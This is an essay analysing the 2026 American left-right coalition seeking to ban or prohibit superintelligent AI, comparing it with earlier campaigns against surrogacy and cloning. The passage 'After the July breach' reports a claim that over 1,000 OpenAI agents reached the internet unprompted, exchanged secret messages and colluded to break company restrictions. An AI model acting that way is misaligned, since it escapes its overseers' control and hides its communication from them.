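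The Future of Life Institute has published polls to support both documents. In the first, of about 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. That figure combines the two answers, so it doesn't show how many people want a permanent ban. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but someone could want strict regulation and still want the United States to develop superintelligence first.

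The second poll, Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), surveyed 1,004 likely voters through web panels on 19 and 20 February and asked them to choose between opposing statements. It found that 80% preferred to keep humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, while 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI and 10% were unsure. It also found that 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it is proven safe. Neither poll's headline figures show what voters would choose if they believed China would go ahead regardless. Even overwhelming public opposition to reproductive cloning never produced a federal law.

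### Six reasons for one prohibition

| Reason | Who gives it | What might satisfy them |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control | Yoshua Bengio; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist | Evidence that superintelligence is safe |
| Jobs | AFL-CIO Tech Institute | Bargaining rights, training and a say in how employers use AI |
| Children's safety | Parents whose children died by suicide after talking to chatbots | Rules for chatbots |
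| Human dignity and religion | Johnnie Moore; Joe Allen, a writer who has worked for Bannon's programme | Possibly nothing |
| Corporate power | Senator Bernie Sanders; Steve Bannon | Public control over the companies |
| National security | Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official; Steve Bannon | Assured human control for Wolfsthal; cutting China off from American technology for Bannon |

The partners don't need to share reasons for opposing superintelligence. Allen told Transformer, in *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, that he was never convinced AI would lead to collective ruin. He objects to transhumanism, the belief that technology can lift people beyond the human condition. He thinks it should worry Christians because it puts human invention above God's creation. A computer scientist who fears extinction can still sign the same statement as Allen, as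 Sunstein's account of agreement without shared reasons would predict.

The coalition would come under strain if the first condition were met and scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. Bengio would then have much less reason to oppose it, because better facts or safeguards could resolve the fear of losing control, as they could the coercion objection to surrogacy. The unions might have more reason to oppose it, since a superintelligent system that worked as intended could do almost any job. Moore has called superintelligence immoral and "completely unnecessary" as well as dangerous, and evidence of safety would address only the danger.

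The second condition helps hold the coalition together, because anyone who opposes superintelligence on principle can sign a conditional prohibition and then keep refusing the "public buy-in" that would end it. The prohibition is better drafted than the progressive letter on research cloning, which set no test for lifting its moratorium. But the signatories have put off deciding who would certify a scientific consensus and how large a majority would count as strong support.

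Two of the coalition's reasons fit a ban on superintelligence poorly. Chatbots that harm children are already on the market, and employers do not need superintelligence to replace staff. These complaints bring people with a strong personal stake into the coalition, but a legislature could satisfy many of those people with ordinary regulation.

### Never, not yet, or with a licence

Supporters of the Statement immediately disagreed about what it called for. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, as distinct from a temporary pause. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called it a moratorium. Hands Off Our Ovaries and the opponents of research cloning had used similarly flexible wording to attract people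 with different aims.

Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, chose the strictest version. On 3 September 2026 he became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

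| Demand | Some of its supporters | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Casar | Never |
| Prohibition on superintelligence | Bannon, Rice and the other signatories of the Statement | On scientific consensus and public support |
| Pause on advanced AI | Sanders and Casar | When federal safety rules are in place |
| Government approval before companies release the most powerful models | Humans First, a conservative campaign group, and Bannon | No end date |
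| Halt to new data centres | Local residents, Humans First and Sanders | After a year, after new laws or never |

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future" (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). His claim is weaker than "never", so some supporters of the permanent ban might accept a conditional one.

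Brendan Steinhauser did not endorse the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar. He is a former organiser in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of the Obama years, and now runs the Alliance for Secure AI. He credited them with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He has worked hard to bring conservatives into the campaign, so if he will not support the ban, few Republican politicians are likely to.

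#### What counts as superintelligence?

Defining superintelligence may be part of the difficulty. Hardin's announcement of the Statement defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some systems already on sale in December 2026 meet that test. The bill also covers systems with warning signs such as the ability to deceive people, which many chatbots have. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, but judges would have to apply the text.

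Opponents of cloning had to decide whether to forbid a laboratory step used for both research and reproduction. AI raises a similar problem, because a company trains a very powerful model in much the same way as a weaker one and may not know beforehand how capable it will be. Sanders and Casar have responded as Weldon did, by restricting the earlier step too. But Weldon's supporters thought destroying an embryo was wrong in itself, while hardly anyone in the AI coalition thinks that about training a model, so its members have more room to bargain over what to restrict.

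#### The move to data centres

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, have given the campaign something to protest against. According to *The newest bipartisan issue* (Weisberger, 2026), a Humans First campaign staged 142 demonstrations in July. Hernando County in Florida had already imposed a one-year pause on applications, but local campaigners wanted a permanent ban. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a one-year moratorium, and state senator Kristen Gonzalez, who had once proposed three years, was working to extend it (Axios, *AI scrambles the political map*).

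Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to pause data centre construction nationally to give Congress time to write rules for AI. For them, stopping construction is a way to slow down the technology. Many residents just want the data centre built somewhere else, and a company can satisfy them by moving it to another county and training the same model there. The protests therefore widen the coalition without showing that its new members care about superintelligence.

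### A joint organisation that lasted a month

Humans First was the most ambitious attempt to put both camps into one organisation. The Center for AI Safety developed the idea with Allen and lent the group money to start, and two people from the center registered it in January 2026. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led its left wing, and Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran whom Steinhauser had recommended, led its right wing. Kremer had helped to organise the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021, before Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol.

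In March dozens of people met in a New York church hall. Allen represented the MAGA movement, and one of the organisers was Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that the joint effort ended a month later. Humans First became an organisation for "grassroots conservatives" led by Kremer. The left wing was to become a separate group, but by the summer it had no announced director and McCoy had left. Allen left because he had wanted the two sides to stay together.

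Kremer told the Examiner that left and right use different language and work in different ways. She told Transformer that an organiser can achieve nothing if her own people don't trust her, and that many of hers would not trust allies who dislike Trump. In Transformer's view, attacks from conservatives close to the president had also played a significant part. Whittier found the same pressure in the campaigns against pornography.

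The attacks continued after the separation. In *Fake MAGA?*, published by the conservative outlet The Daily Wire, Berrien accused Humans First of posing as conservative while using a leftist network to set up its protests. Others called the group a front for effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has spent heavily on AI safety. The movement's main charitable funder, now called Coefficient Giving, had given the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million by early 2024. Kremer says Humans First has taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Coefficient Giving. She also says the group has not yet repaid the center's loan, but will not disclose its size. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this.

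The accusation does more harm because the group has not published its accounts. Kathleen Sloan could answer a similar charge by declaring that she was pro-choice. Kremer can point to her record of supporting Trump, but that does not show who is paying for the campaign.

Cooperation has been easier locally. At a protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, some progressives worried that Humans First stood for things they opposed, including attacks on women's rights. Renee Spaziani, a local organiser who identifies with neither side, had not known about Kremer's part in the January 6 rally. She told the progressives to concentrate on the data centre, and Democrats and Republicans marched together. They were opposing a company in their own town and did not need to trust Kremer to do so.

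### Trump, China and the states

In the surrogacy and cloning campaigns, cooperating usually hurt feminists more than conservatives, because their partners were close to people working to restrict abortion. In the AI coalition, cooperating hurts conservatives more. Trump wants the United States to build superintelligence before China does, and he told the United Nations in September that whoever wins it "wins". A Republican who attacks that policy challenges the leader of the party, whereas Sanders can please his own voters by attacking it.

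Conservative campaigners have tried to avoid the choice by appealing to Trump as loyal supporters. In May more than 60 of them, including Bannon, signed a letter from Humans First asking him to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release. Kremer (2026) had asked in The Washington Times for "commonsense regulations and safeguards". But a source familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in Humans First had any influence in the White House. In September *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers* (Talcott, 2026) reported that a bus tour against data centres would cause more trouble for Republican candidates in close races.

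#### Bannon and Sanders on one stage

The coalition appeared most publicly at the Pro-Human Assembly, organised by the Future of Life Institute in Washington on 15 September 2026, where Bannon spoke directly after Sanders. Both attacked the power of technology companies, but they disagreed about China (Curi 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to regulation at home.

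This disagreement is about how to carry out the ban, so the partners cannot set it aside the way opponents of surrogacy set aside abortion. A treaty requires inspections and some trust between the American and Chinese governments. An embargo is compatible with a treaty, but if the United States imposes one first, China may have less reason to sign. Bannon's position could also become an argument against the ban, because someone who thinks Chinese control of superintelligence would be the worst result may decide that the United States has to build it first. House Speaker Mike Johnson has already rejected a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States.

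#### The fight over state laws

The allies have done better at stopping bills. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year freeze on enforcing state AI laws. Bannon, Democrats, child-safety groups and attorneys general from both parties had all campaigned against the freeze. They could defend the states' right to legislate without agreeing on what the laws should require. The vote came before the Statement, and it did not end federal opposition to state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

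Politicians can also cooperate across parties to weaken regulation. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. It could still appeal to coalition members who mainly want any national rule.

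#### After the July breach

A scandal has helped the coalition against superintelligence, as the Baby M case helped opponents of surrogacy. According to Sanders's office, in July 2026 more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. In September, leaders of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Trump replied that the industry's warnings were exaggerated.

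Congress did not respond with a ban. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. By late September, the only action that looked plausible before the midterm elections was a weak measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). The breach had no victim like Mary Beth Whitehead. The parents who had lost children could move an audience as she did, but their cases were arguments for regulating chatbots.

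### Where the comparison fails

An infertile couple who want a surrogate can describe a loss that almost everyone understands, and their claim did much to weaken the American bans. No individual has a comparable claim to superintelligence. The nearest equivalent would be patients who hope it will cure them, like the people who lobbied for research cloning. The Statement's supporters try to answer them in advance by arguing that specialised AI tools can deliver cures without the danger. That argument will hold only as long as the tools keep producing results and companies cannot plausibly promise much more from superintelligence.

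AI companies have far more to spend than fertility clinics ever did. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in 2025 with more than $100 million. A pro-AI fund gave more than $5 million in support to Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida. Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards, had also raised over $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The left-wing opponents of cloning had only a handful of lobbyists. But customers and investors want AI companies' products, and so do armed forces, which never depended on surrogacy.

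Foreign competition also undermines a ban on superintelligence more than a ban on surrogacy. A French couple who go to California for a surrogate do not defeat the French ban, and such travel may even have helped it to last. But if a Chinese company built a superintelligent system that nobody could control, an American ban would have protected nobody. Sanders and Casar recognise this and would direct the government to seek international agreements. A treaty would need the countries with the largest AI industries to join, just as a treaty against surrogacy would need the countries with the clinics, but one refusal could be enough to ruin the AI treaty.

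A surrogacy ban largely succeeds if it prevents nine contracts in ten, but a ban on superintelligence could fail because of a single violation if the signatories are right about the danger. Its supporters would have to prevent every serious attempt for as long as the ban lasted, while better chips and methods might make each attempt cheaper.

Americans were also using AI widely at work and at home before anybody tried to ban its most powerful form, whereas European governments banned surrogacy while the trade was small. Most American users could keep their present tools under the prohibition in the Statement, but they might lose them under the broader definition in the Sanders bill, and opponents will probably say so.

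Unlike surrogacy brokers, leaders of the AI industry have joined in the warnings about their own technology. The coalition can therefore cite people whom nobody can dismiss as ignorant of it, but they may not be reliable allies. In 1998 the biotechnology industry endorsed a narrow ban on cloning and lost interest once the broad one had failed. An AI company could likewise support a slowdown that binds its competitors, or a licensing system too expensive for new firms, and still oppose a permanent ban.

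### Sturdier or weaker than its forerunners?

One reason to think the AI coalition is sturdier is that its members' goals don't threaten each other. Feminists who campaigned with Catholics were helping people who wanted to outlaw abortion, but a union that wants to protect jobs is no threat to an evangelical who wants to protect children. The clean-food campaigners of the nineteenth century had similarly compatible goals. Members of the AI coalition still disagree about immigration, abortion and Trump, but those disagreements don't affect what an AI law should say.

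The coalition against superintelligence also has an organiser that both left and right will work with, the Future of Life Institute. It has the same role that Jeremy Rifkin had in the campaigns against surrogacy and cloning, with more staff and money than he had. Many of the people who would benefit from a ban also have something definite to lose without one. Olson's theory predicts that scattered voters will organise badly against a concentrated industry, but unions, parents' groups and residents near data centres are already organised.

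The main reason to think the coalition is weaker is that its members want different things. Sanders wants a permanent ban and a pause, most of the famous signatories want a conditional prohibition, and the main conservative groups ask for regulation. Opponents of surrogacy at least agreed on ending paid contracts. A government could divide the coalition by offering chatbot rules to parents, bargaining rights to unions and a federal safety test to Humans First, which would leave the people who fear extinction with few allies. New York's legislators did something similar in 2020 when they combined legal surrogacy with a bill of rights for surrogates.

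The coalition's cooperation has also been shallow so far. Public figures risk very little by signing a statement, and the one organisation that asked activists from both camps to work together split after a month. Bannon and Sanders shared a stage for an afternoon. Even Sloan and Lahl, who had campaigned together for years, did not get their movements to join them.

On this evidence, the coalition is better placed than its forerunners to win regulation, but worse placed to win the ban its statement calls for. Its members widely agree that companies should not release dangerous systems unchecked, and they could support a law to that effect without settling whether superintelligence would always be wrong. For a ban, they would have to settle that question, define the technology and agree on how to deal with China.

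The November midterms made the conservative half of the coalition more important. *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that one congresswoman called for both a superintelligence ban and a pause on advanced AI. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says that members of the new Congress want strict rules but that any bill will have to survive a veto from Trump. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In the 2001 cloning votes, left-wing allies added a few votes to a majority that conservatives already had. An AI bill that Trump opposed would need dozens of Republican votes, and the groups trying to win those votes have not asked for a ban.
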